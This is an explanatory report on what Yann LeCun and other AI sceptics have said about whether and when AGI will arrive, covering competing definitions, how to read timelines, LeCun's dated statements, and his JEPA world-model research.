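# What Yann LeCun and other AI sceptics have said about whether and when artificial general intelligence will arrive

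## What AGI means and what a sceptic can doubt

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches people across most of what human intelligence can do. The goal is about as old as the field of AI, though for long periods few researchers would admit to it. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, associates the term with a small community that kept the idea alive after interest in AI slumped in the 1990s. One of its members, Ben Goertzel, recalls that anyone who talked about building thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". By 2026, many of the largest AI companies had made AGI a stated goal, and the idea had guided trillions of dollars of investment.

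AI sceptics doubt some part of this programme. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind today's AI. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with the Google executive James Manyika, he said there was "no question in my mind" that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, although many people assume he thinks they never will be. A reader therefore has to know what a sceptic means by AGI and which claim about it they dispute.

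### The main terms

LeCun prefers the phrase "human-level AI" because he denies that human intelligence is general. He uses it for a system with all human capabilities, perhaps better than humans in some domains. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and they add that the first such system will already be superhuman on many of them. Matching all human capabilities is harder than matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, so the same person should give a later date for LeCun's human-level AI than for DeepMind's AGI.

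Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far better than people at virtually all tasks. Genewein and colleagues describe an ASI that would reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. A system that only matched experts on a broad set of tasks would fall between their AGI and their ASI. People use these terms loosely. LeCun likes "ASI" as a label for advanced intelligence in general because the term carries no assumptions about human intelligence, and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" really mean ASI.

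Developers train a large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next piece of text, and then train it further to follow instructions, reason and act. Nobody can know exactly which word will follow a sentence, but the number of possible words is finite, so the model can assign a probability to each. In the later training, people rate the model's answers, or a computer checks them if they are programs or mathematical proofs. The developers then adjust the model towards the answers that did well.

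Scaling means improving a model with more computing power, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), while keeping largely the same method. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware has delivered about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on computing has grown about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Together these multiply to 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would mean a factor of ten billion. Counting better algorithms as scaling stretches the term a little, but Genewein and colleagues attribute those gains mostly to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. These figures don't measure how much ability the extra computing will produce, which is the subject of much of the argument between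 sceptics and their opponents.

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive, given as a date, a range of dates or a probability that it will arrive by some date.

### How the definition moves the date

A system might beat most people at any problem they could solve on paper, such as tax returns, proofs, contracts and diagnoses from a written case, yet be unable to tidy a kitchen when connected to a robot.

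This system is probably AGI by DeepMind's definition, since the problems it can solve on paper cover most cognitive tasks and Genewein and colleagues leave predictions about robotics aside. It fails Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine must walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. It also falls short of human-level AI in LeCun's sense. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Whether this system meets that definition depends on how much paid work is done at a desk and how much supervision the system needs.

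Suppose the paper-solver appears in 2028 and a robot that can tidy any kitchen appears in 2040. Two forecasters could predict both events correctly and still disagree about whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2040, because they define AGI differently.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, sorts definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether the system must be able to do the tasks straight away or only be able to learn them. The second is the range of tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. A robot that couldn't tidy a kitchen on Monday but had taught itself to by Friday would meet a "can learn" definition on Monday and a "can do" definition only on Friday.

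A definition of AGI can also require a system to perform evenly across different abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. It adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100%, where 100% is AGI. A strong result in one area cannot make up for a missing ability in another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the models researchers tested this way in 2024 and 2025 had a "jagged" profile, with strong results in areas that depend on knowledge and severe gaps elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories. They therefore did not pass, however well they did on average. The same paper points out that the definition leaves unclear whether it is enough for a system to perform when someone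 prompts it.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. It assesses Astra against many proposed tests. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one that let it keep its earlier reasoning between steps. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had cautioned that a top score would not prove AGI.

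Other experts disagree about whether and when AGI arrived. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had announced it in 2023, because language models could by then do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. They equate generality with breadth, so a system can be general while still being rather bad at most things, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet first. So experts who all knew roughly what the models could do disagreed about whether AGI had arrived three years earlier, had just arrived or did not exist yet.

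### Five separate doubts

A sceptic may doubt that AGI is possible, that the concept is sound, that AGI is near, that current methods lead to it, or that it is dangerous. Newspapers tend to treat these doubts as one attitude, but a person can easily hold some of them without the others.

The classic sceptics about whether AGI is possible are the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who both argued that no computer could reproduce the human mind. Anyone who thinks AGI impossible must also think that it is not near and that current methods will not produce it. They can still think AI dangerous, since a machine well short of AGI could do great harm.

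None of the other four implies that AGI is impossible. LeCun rejects the word "general" but has no doubt that machines will equal people. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the most persistent critic of language models, also appears to think AGI is possible. The headline of Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) suggests that he expects AGI to come later.

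Marcus disputes the method. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, a stage interview from 2026, he argues that pure language models will not reach AGI unless developers combine neural networks with symbolic techniques, the explicit rules and logic of older AI. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported in April, LeCun said that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars behind it was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". Genewein and colleagues, who work for a company that is trying to build AGI, write that it is unclear whether today's approach is sufficient to get there, or can be extended to do so.

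Someone who doubts the method can still expect AGI soon, because a different method might work. LeCun has at times sounded hopeful that his own will work soon. Someone could also believe that scaling will eventually lead to AGI but expect the necessary chips and power stations to take forty years.

Doubt about the date alone is common among people who build these systems. In *the last few months have been devastating*, Marcus reports that Andrej Karpathy, who formerly ran AI at Tesla and worked at OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away. That is sceptical by Silicon Valley standards, but it assumes AGI is coming. Marcus also writes that Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for his work on learning by trial and error, had come to agree with Marcus's critique of LLMs, though this doesn't show when Sutton expects AGI.

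The three winners of the 2018 prize disagree about how dangerous AI is. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, while Hinton and Bengio are deeply concerned about the risks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect it to have major effects but reject the extreme scenarios of both doom and utopia. A person might also expect AGI in two years and think it harmless, or expect it in sixty years and think preparations should start now.

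In practice the doubts often occur together, because if current methods fail, AGI will probably arrive later, and a distant danger feels less pressing than a close one. But each of these steps is a further judgement that a sceptic can reject.

### How to read a timeline

Forecasts of AGI that sound alike can mean different things. Someone who says in December 2026 that AGI will arrive "within a decade" is giving a latest date. They are confident that it will exist by the end of 2036, and may well expect it in 2028. Someone who says at the same time that AGI is "at least a decade" away is giving an earliest date, so it could arrive in 2037, in 2100 or never. Someone who gives "a 50% chance by 2035" is setting neither limit, and thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by the end of that year.

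That last kind of statement gives a median, the point with half the probability on either side, and a median says little about the tails, meaning the chances of a very early or a very late arrival. Take two forecasters who both give 50% by 2035. The first thinks there is a 5% chance by 2030 and a 95% chance by 2040. The second gives 25% by 2030 and only 60% by 2040. A government that wants to know whether to be ready by 2030 would hear one chance in twenty from the first and one in four from the second, although a headline would report the same year for both. (The median of a survey is something else again. It is the middle answer among many people, and it can hide wide disagreement between them.)

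Genewein and colleagues also caution that small errors in an exponential growth rate compound quickly, so a mean or median forecast "may not be very informative for decision-making". For example, if effective compute grows eightfold a year instead of their figure of tenfold, it will multiply by about one billion over ten years rather than ten billion.

People who repeat a timeline can easily drop its conditions. In October 2024 LeCun told the Indian science magazine Shaastra (*The future of AI is not LLMs*, 2024) that if all the current theories work and there are no big obstacles, researchers will know in six or seven years whether they are on a good path towards animal-level intelligence. Human-level intelligence might then come "within the decade", "if we are lucky". It would be a mistake to quote this best case as his central estimate. The date is also uncertain. Six or seven years from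 2024 is 2030 or 2031, so "the decade" cannot be the 2020s. He may have meant ten years from the interview (2034) or ten years from the first milestone (about 2041).

Forecasts are also easier to compare when we know when each person spoke and about what. Karpathy's decade began in 2025, so it ends around 2035. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years and defines it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. His date and LeCun's refer to different achievements, which explains part of the gap between them.

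### Where the main figures stand

The table shows where the main sceptics stand on the five doubts, with some prominent believers and worriers for contrast. A dash means the person's statements above leave the question open.

| | AGI is possible | The concept is sound | It is near | Current methods lead to it | It is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Accepts | Doubts | Doubts for the next few years | Doubts | Doubts |
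| Gary Marcus | Accepts | — | Doubts | Doubts | — |
| Richard Sutton | — | — | — | Doubts, according to Marcus | — |
| Andrej Karpathy | Accepts | — | Doubts: a decade away, as of 2025 | — | — |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | — | — | — | — | Doubt the extreme scenarios |
| John Lucas and Roger Penrose | Doubt | — | Doubt | Doubt | — |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Accept | — | — | — | Accept |
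| Demis Hassabis | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts: two to three years | — | — |
| Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman | Accept | Accept | Accept: already here | Accept | — |

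## Yann LeCun on whether and when human-level AI will arrive

LeCun accepts that human-level AI will come, and he has given rough dates for it since at least 2017. In April 2017, when he ran AI research at Facebook, he thought it was still decades away (Castellanos, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, 2017). He was more hopeful, though still cautious, in a 2026 lecture at Brown University, where he said that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human intelligence (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

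LeCun made his name in the late 1980s with the convolutional neural network, an image-recognition design still used in phone cameras, medical scanners and driver-assistance systems. The World Economic Forum's *Yann LeCun*, a short biography, lists research posts at AT&T and NEC before he joined New York University in 2003 and Meta, then called Facebook, in 2013. He was the founding director of Meta's AI research laboratory, FAIR.

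In November 2025 LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that he was leaving. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, at the World Economic Forum's meeting in January 2026, he said his opinion of LLMs had made him unpopular at Meta and the tens of billions of dollars it was putting into data centres had contributed to his departure. He sounded more content in a talk in Paris that July, covered by The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026). Zuckerberg and Meta's technology chief had backed his research, he said, but during 2025 the company concentrated on catching up with its rivals' LLMs, in the belief that scale alone would deliver human-level AI. He also gave a commercial reason for leaving, which was that the first uses of his research would be in running factories and engines,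 while Meta's business is connecting people.

His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), builds world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change, including as a result of the system's own actions. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, LeCun incorporated it in Paris in December 2025, and in March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. It also has offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. In *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in the company, Gamble names industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare as AMI's markets.

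FutureSearch notes that LeCun has indicated AMI may have no product for about five years. FutureSearch's own median forecast for a first public release is March 2028, and it gives a 21% chance that a world model will beat the leading LLMs on a real benchmark by 2028.

### What he has said, and when

Many of LeCun's best-known lines use the word "never" about a method of reaching human-level AI, not about human-level AI itself. In a 2025 interview on the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology podcast, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* dates to May, he said that the field would not reach human-level AI just by scaling LLMs. Fortune (2025) repeated the remark when it covered his new company. That December, he described the industry's plan as training LLMs further, adding synthetic data, hiring thousands of people to school the system, and inventing new tweaks to reinforcement learning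 (training by reward), and he called the plan "complete bullshit". The episode description, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), is titled "Why LLMs Will Never Get Us to AGI".

He has kept this view through 2026. According to the description of a May podcast, Unsupervised Learning's *Ep 86* (2026), he thinks LLMs are useful products but a dead end on the path to human-level intelligence. In an interview published at the end of November by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he said that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI, because systems have to understand the real world.

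Some of these claims are stronger than others. If a laboratory trained its models on years of video as well as text, the claim about text alone would no longer apply to them, but the claim about scaling LLMs might still apply. If developers changed the design enough, it would be hard to say whether the result was still an LLM, and LeCun and his opponents might both think they had been proved right.

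He has also consistently described progress as gradual. In Seoul in October 2026, he argued that AI advances step by step across many fields, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and rule humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). In a Davos interview summarised in Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), he expected several conceptual breakthroughs, which would first appear in obscure papers that nobody would pay attention to until someone demonstrated their power five years later. If that is right, at least some of the ideas behind a human-level system in 2035 would have to be published by about 2030.

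The table lists LeCun's main statements. In some he predicts when human-level AI will arrive, in others he predicts when an earlier milestone will be reached, and in several he says only which method will fail. The table also draws on Currin's (2024) report of a lecture at Columbia University, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, and a long 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

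| Date | Occasion | His words, or a paraphrase | What the statement is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Wall Street Journal article (Castellanos) | "still quite far from building artificial general intelligence" | Human-level AI: decades away, in the reporter's paraphrase |
| 2023 | Public remarks | "no question" that it will come | Human-level AI: perhaps decades off |
| March 2024 | Lex Fridman Podcast | LLMs are "missing essential components" | The method. Fridman adds that LeCun believes AGI will come "one day" |
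| October 2024 | Interview in Chennai (Shaastra) | "if we are lucky, human-level intelligence within the decade" | First, knowing in six or seven years whether the path to animal-level AI is a good one; then human-level AI |
| 18 October 2024 | Lecture at Columbia (Currin) | "Existing systems don't understand the world as well as a housecat" | Today's systems compared with a cat |
| November 2024 | Podcast | Paraphrase: quite possibly within a decade | Human-level AI, with an estimate close to those of Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis |
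| May 2025 | Big Technology podcast (Language Log) | "This is just not going to happen" | Human-level AI by scaling LLMs |
| December 2025 | The Information Bottleneck | "It's just never going to work" | Superintelligence by training LLMs further |
| January 2026 | Interview at Davos (Stellar Moments) | Paraphrase: within ten years, but not next year | Human-level AI |
| January 2026 | Talk at Davos (Kahn) | "This is going to be the next AI revolution" | World models, with no date |
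| April 2026 | Lecture at Brown (Brown University) | "not yet at human intelligence" | Being convinced of a good path: five years "at the very best" |
| Mid-2026 | Interview (Gamble) | "Absolutely no" | Whether today's models will reach human level |
| July 2026 | RAISE Summit, Paris (The Next Web) | Paraphrase: no machine can do what a 10-year-old or even a house cat can | Today's systems compared with children and cats |
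| October 2026 | Panel in Seoul (박) | Paraphrase: AI advances gradually across many fields | The manner of arrival, with no date |
| November 2026 | Interview (IT之家) | Paraphrase: never by training on text alone | The method, with no date |

LeCun's latest estimate in years appears to be the one from his lecture at Brown, which was for finding the path to human-level AI. His latest estimate for human-level AI itself is the ten-year figure from Davos. That figure comes from a summary of the interview, so the wording may not be his.

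### From decades to about one decade

LeCun's estimate has become shorter, but by less than the change of wording suggests. If "decades" meant two decades in April 2017, he was predicting April 2037. Ten years from January 2026 is January 2036, about a year earlier. Nearly nine years passed between the two estimates, so "decades" would have become roughly one decade even if he had never changed his mind. If he meant three or four decades in 2017, he has since brought the date forward by about ten or twenty years.

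LeCun's 2023 remark makes it more likely that he really changed his mind. He said "perhaps decades" then, which suggests the 2040s or later, although "perhaps" could mean sooner. By autumn 2024 he was willing to talk about the mid-2030s as a realistic possibility.

He may have brought his predicted dates forward, while thinking no better of LLMs, because his own research had begun to work. He told Gamble that he had spent more than 15 years trying to build systems that learn how the world behaves, and "essentially" failed for the first ten because he was trying to predict video pixel by pixel. His newer systems predict a simplified description of the scene. According to Stellar Moments, they can detect physically impossible events in a video, such as a ball stopping in mid-air or disappearing, because these differ sharply from what the systems predicted.

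LeCun's estimate of when researchers will know whether they are on the right track has barely moved since late 2024. In Chennai he told Shaastra six or seven years, which means 2030 or 2031, and at Brown he said five, which means April 2031. The milestone became slightly more ambitious, changing from a good path towards animal-level intelligence to a good path towards human intelligence. But he also hedged more at Brown, saying that researchers "might be convinced", whereas in Chennai he had said that they "will know" if all goes well.

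The Brown lecture is harder to reconcile with the Davos interview. If researchers become convinced of the path in 2031 at the very earliest, and human-level AI arrives by the start of 2036, they have less than five years to turn a promising approach into a finished machine. LeCun could believe this if he thinks the last stage is short. More probably, he expects it to take ten years if things go fairly well, and thinks they often won't. The lecture deserves more weight because Brown quoted him directly, while Stellar Moments did not quote him on the date. The trade publication Capacity, reporting on another interview, also says he concluded that human-level AI is not coming any time soon.

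LeCun says the early dates would require luck, and he sets no limit on the late ones. At Brown he said the work was "almost certainly much harder than we think", because over 70 years of AI it always had been. He gives no probabilities in any of these statements, so nobody can work out a median from them. A headline that says he predicts 2035 is more precise than he has been.

The argument from 70 years of disappointment applies to LeCun's own method as much as to anybody else's, since world models could also look promising and then stall. But he also draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. He told Shaastra that a field can be devoted to one approach until a single hint suggests that another way of looking at the problem may change everything, "and then you have a revolution". He gave speech recognition in 2009–10 and computer vision in 2013 as examples, and expected robotics to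 be next. He therefore has reasons for both ends of his range, because AI as a whole has always taken longer than people thought, but parts of it have changed very fast once someone found the right method.

LeCun now also has a financial interest in the question. He founded AMI, a company that builds world models, and he gains if investors believe that LLMs are a dead end and that his own method will soon succeed. But he already doubted LLMs while he worked for Meta, which was releasing its own. He told Fridman in March 2024 that they lacked essential components. The money does not seem to have shortened his timeline either. In his Brown lecture, the month after AMI raised its billion dollars, he said that human-level AI was "going to take a while".

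How sceptical LeCun's estimate sounds depends a good deal on whose estimate it is compared with. In November 2024 he considered it close to those of Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Hassabis. At Davos in January 2026 it still matched that of Hassabis, who said "five to 10 years" and thought that one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. Kahn contrasts both men with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told the same meeting that AI models would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. By October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. LeCun gave no new date in Seoul that month, or in the interview reported in November. Unless LeCun has privately changed his mind, their estimates have diverged since January mostly because Hassabis revised his.

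LeCun has explained why the achievements of LLMs in 2026 would not necessarily change his forecast. In Seoul he said that, except in mathematics and software development, AI was reproducing knowledge that people had already accumulated. He had earlier told Gamble that in those two fields manipulating symbols is itself a kind of reasoning, so a system trained on symbols can do well. His position is consistent, but it means that progress in mathematics and software, the fastest-moving parts of AI, counts for very little in his forecast.

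### Cats, dogs and people

LeCun often measures AI progress against animal intelligence. He expects machines to reach the level of a cat, then a dog, then a person, and he thinks today's systems have not reached the level of a cat. To many people this sounds like a joke or an insult to the engineers, because these systems can pass the bar exam.

The comparison with animals covers only some abilities. A cat can't read, but it can cross a cluttered room, judge a jump and change its plan when a chair moves. In his Columbia lecture, LeCun said he wanted systems that could plan down to the most basic levels of action, which many animals can do and LLMs cannot. He told Fridman that nothing animals learn has to do with language, and that the same is true of most of what people learn in their first few years. He sees animals as examples of intelligence without language, and thinks LLMs lack most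 of that intelligence.

He connects this with Moravec's paradox, named after the robotics pioneer Hans Moravec. Computers can easily play chess or solve integrals, which people find hard, but have difficulty picking up an object, which people do without thinking. On this view, a machine could be far better at mathematics than any mathematician years before one is as capable as a cat. So LeCun can say that AI is below the level of a cat without expecting it to be bad at everything a cat can't do.

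The description of the Information Bottleneck episode says that the hardest problem in AI is reaching the level of a dog, not that of a human. LeCun said at Davos that LLMs had been so successful because "language is easy". If both claims are right, most of the remaining work is in reaching dog-level AI, and the step from there to human level is comparatively small. That would also explain the forecast he gave Shaastra that human-level AI might follow soon after researchers confirm a path to animal-level AI.

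One objection is that dogs have understood the physical world for a very long time without inventing writing, law or algebra, so people may differ from them by more than language. LeCun could answer that engineers don't have to repeat evolution, because they already have systems that handle language well. He told Gamble that he expects language to serve as "an interface to a system that thinks". Nobody can know whether it will be easy to combine language with an understanding of the physical world until a dog-level system exists.

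The animals are also rather vague milestones, because there is no agreed test for distinguishing a cat-level machine from a dog-level one. His human examples are easier to check. A 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and a 10-year-old can learn in one go to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher. In July 2026 he was still pointing out that there were no domestic robots or level-5 self-driving cars, meaning ones that can drive themselves anywhere in any conditions. A household robot that learned a new chore after one demonstration would be a clear sign that his first milestones had been reached, whatever method its makers had used. If they had used a scaled-up LLM, it would also be a clear sign that he was wrong about the method.

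### "No such thing as AGI"

LeCun has said that there is no such thing as AGI. In a talk at MIT, he also said that machines would "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". Most people would call such machines AGI, so he can seem to contradict himself.

The two statements are compatible because he takes the word "general" literally. "I hate that term," he said of AGI at Columbia, and explained that humans are highly specialised. People think their intelligence is general because they can only think of problems that a human mind can imagine. There may be a vast number of other problems that no human could solve or even notice.

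LeCun expects machines to surpass people at every kind of problem people can handle. But he thinks people can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems, so he denies that matching them would make a machine general. A machine could beat every human at every human skill and still be specialised in his sense, because it would be unable to handle most possible problems.

LeCun's disagreement with people who forecast AGI is therefore partly about what the term means. He predicts that machines will eventually surpass humans in every domain, which goes well beyond Google DeepMind's median-human standard, so he expects AGI by that standard. But he thinks nobody will ever build AGI as he defines it, or needs to.

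Hardly anyone who predicts AGI means a system that can solve every conceivable problem, so when LeCun says that AGI does not exist, he is refuting a claim that few people make. He has also used the term in the ordinary way. In 2017 he told the Wall Street Journal that researchers were far from building "artificial general intelligence", and "certainly far from superhuman AI", which makes sense only if AGI could be built. His later objection is to the name, and he has proposed several replacements. At Columbia he preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence", a term that Meta had adopted internally and that he took with him as the name of his company. By 2026 he favoured "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence".

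None of this makes him doubt the outcome. According to Stellar Moments, he pictures people in 2035 wearing smart glasses with AI assistants and dealing with these systems as politicians and professors deal with staff who are smarter than they are. He thinks that increasing the total amount of intelligence on the planet is "intrinsically good".

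## Why LeCun thinks language models will not reach human level

LeCun's dates depend on his claim that developers cannot reach human-level AI by improving LLMs. If they could, the ten years he gave at Davos would probably be too long, because developers would not need the conceptual breakthroughs he expects. He argues that text holds too little information about the physical world, that predicting every detail is the wrong way to learn about it, and that LLMs produce answers without planning them. He and other critics of LLMs have also argued that small errors accumulate until a long answer is almost certain to be wrong.

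### What a child sees and what a model reads

By LeCun's figures for how much data the eyes send to the brain, a four-year-old has taken in about as much data by sight as a large LLM trains on. The LLM trains on roughly 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about 3 bytes each, or about 9 × 10^13 bytes. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. LeCun told Gamble that about a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain and that each carries about one byte a second, so two eyes supply 2 megabytes a second, or 1.15 × 10^14 bytes over the four years. LeCun estimated in Paris that a person would need some 400,000 years to read the LLM's training text, The Next Web reported.

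Children learn from far fewer words than LLMs do, but the calculation shows that, contrary to a common impression, they don't learn from far less data once their whole experience is counted. It also implies that a developer who has used all the text on the internet has used only a small part of the data that exists.

The child may have received less useful information than the model, even if the byte counts are equal. A camera pointed at a blank wall for 16,000 hours would produce as many bytes before compression. One moment of ordinary vision is nearly identical to the next, while a sentence such as "unsupported objects fall" condenses many observations into a few bytes. LeCun accepts that video is redundant, but he thinks it contains a lot of information about how the world works, and that children learn about gravity and motion from what they see, without labels.

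People blind from birth receive none of these 10^14 bytes of visual data, yet they reason and plan as well as anyone else, so human intelligence doesn't require that data. They still have touch, hearing and movement, though, so their case doesn't show that text alone would be enough.

LeCun's own research also suggests that the amount of data is not the main problem. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a video model that LeCun helped to build at Meta. The model trained on more than a million hours of video, about 60 times the waking hours of a four-year-old, but it understands the world far less well than the child does. LeCun could plausibly answer that the method of learning matters too, and that a child learns by moving around, touching things and finding out what happens. His argument would then depend on the method and much less on the data.

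### Predicting the world without drawing it

Many developers already train their models on images and video as well as text. They cut each picture into small squares, convert the squares into the same kind of input as words and train the model to predict what comes next. "Frankly, it doesn't work that well," LeCun said of this method in his interview with Manyika.

An LLM can give a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Even for a small colour image, 256 pixels square with 256 levels each of red, green and blue, the number of possible images has about 473,000 digits.

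LeCun's example is a pen balanced on your hand. If you let go, you know it will fall, but not in which direction. If left and right are equally likely, a pixel where the pen might land on the left will be black in half of the possible futures and white in the other half. A model that has to produce a single picture must choose one shade for that pixel. If black is 0 and white is 1, guessing either gives an average squared error of 0.5, while guessing mid-grey gives 0.25. Training to minimise that error therefore pushes the model towards drawing two faint grey pens, a result that never occurs. When thousands of details are unpredictable, the whole picture becomes a blur.

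LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which makes predictions without generating a picture. One neural network, the encoder, turns a video into a set of numbers called a representation or embedding. A second network, the predictor, uses one representation to predict another. A useful representation of the falling pen might include that it ends up lying flat but leave out which way it fell. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules.

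To train V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues cut video clips into small blocks and hid some of them. The encoder (E) turned the visible blocks into numbers, from which the predictor (P) estimated the numbers for the hidden blocks. A second copy of the encoder (E′) processed the complete clip and supplied the correct answers. Training then reduced the size of this difference, counted only over the hidden blocks:

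‖P(E(visible blocks), positions of hidden blocks) − E′(complete clip)‖

The system can easily make perfect predictions without learning anything if the encoder produces the same numbers for every clip, say all zeros. Researchers call this representation collapse.

V-JEPA 2 avoids it by making the second encoder a slowly moving average of the first. Training directly adjusts only the first encoder and the predictor, so the system can't reduce its error simply by changing the correct answers to zeros. Another remedy is to add a penalty, such as the SIGReg term in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), which is large when the representations bunch together. A constant output would make the prediction error zero but the penalty high. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the method to self-driving cars, describes the aim of such penalties as maximising the information in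 the representation.

The encoder therefore has to keep as much information as possible while leaving out what the predictor cannot predict. But an unpredictable detail may be important. A driver often can't tell when a traffic light will change, but a representation that left out the colour of the light for that reason would be useless for driving. For each use, researchers have to test whether a JEPA keeps the right details.

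The argument about blurred pictures is also weaker than it was, because it applies to models that must give one best guess. Diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into an image, can produce a sharp picture of one possible future instead of an average of them all. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a generative world model, which produces the images themselves. It can generate up to a minute of high-resolution video, and the company expects it to keep improving as it is trained with more computing power.

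LeCun can still argue that generating pixels is wasteful. A robot doesn't need to predict the pattern on the wallpaper to work out whether a cup will tip over. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the robot version of V-JEPA 2 takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while planning by generating pixels takes about four minutes under comparable conditions. V-JEPA 2 is much faster, but a 16-second pause before every movement would still make a task like clearing a table very slow.

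### What JEPA models have achieved

V-JEPA 2 identified the action in 77.3% of clips on Something-Something v2, a test in which recognising the movement matters more than recognising the objects. On Epic-Kitchens-100, which tests whether a system can anticipate what someone in a kitchen will do next, it scored 39.7 on a measure of how often the right answer is among the top five guesses, 44% better than the previous best model. Assran and colleagues then connected it to an LLM so that it could answer questions about videos, and the combination scored 84.0% on the PerceptionTest benchmark. This fits LeCun's idea that language should be an interface to a system that thinks, but it also means his video model needed an LLM to answer questions.

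For robots, the team trained an additional predictor that takes the robot's actions into account, using less than 62 hours of robot video. They then used it with robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no training data, and the arms picked up and moved unfamiliar objects. The researchers specified each task with a picture of the goal, adding pictures of the intermediate steps for longer tasks.

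Choosing those steps is a large part of the problem. Quentin Garrido, an AMI Labs researcher who also worked on V-JEPA 2, described one solution at a conference in Seoul (김, 2026, *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*). In earlier research, a robot arm had a 0% success rate on a pick-and-place task when it planned the whole task at once. The rate rose to 70% when a higher-level world model first chose intermediate goals and a lower-level one worked out the movements.

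Meta has continued the work without LeCun. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models of different sizes, up to 8 billion parameters. Their data included 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, about as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. The encoder the models were built on had already trained on far more. They found that the prediction error followed the curve L(C) = A·C^(α − γ ln C) + E, where L is the error, C is the computing used in training, E is the error that no amount of computing would remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The curve also predicted the error of models larger than the ones used to fit it.

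In a simulated kitchen, only models with at least 2 billion parameters, trained with more than 10^22 arithmetic operations, could solve tasks that involved moving objects. Smaller models often opened the robot's gripper by accident and dropped what it was holding.

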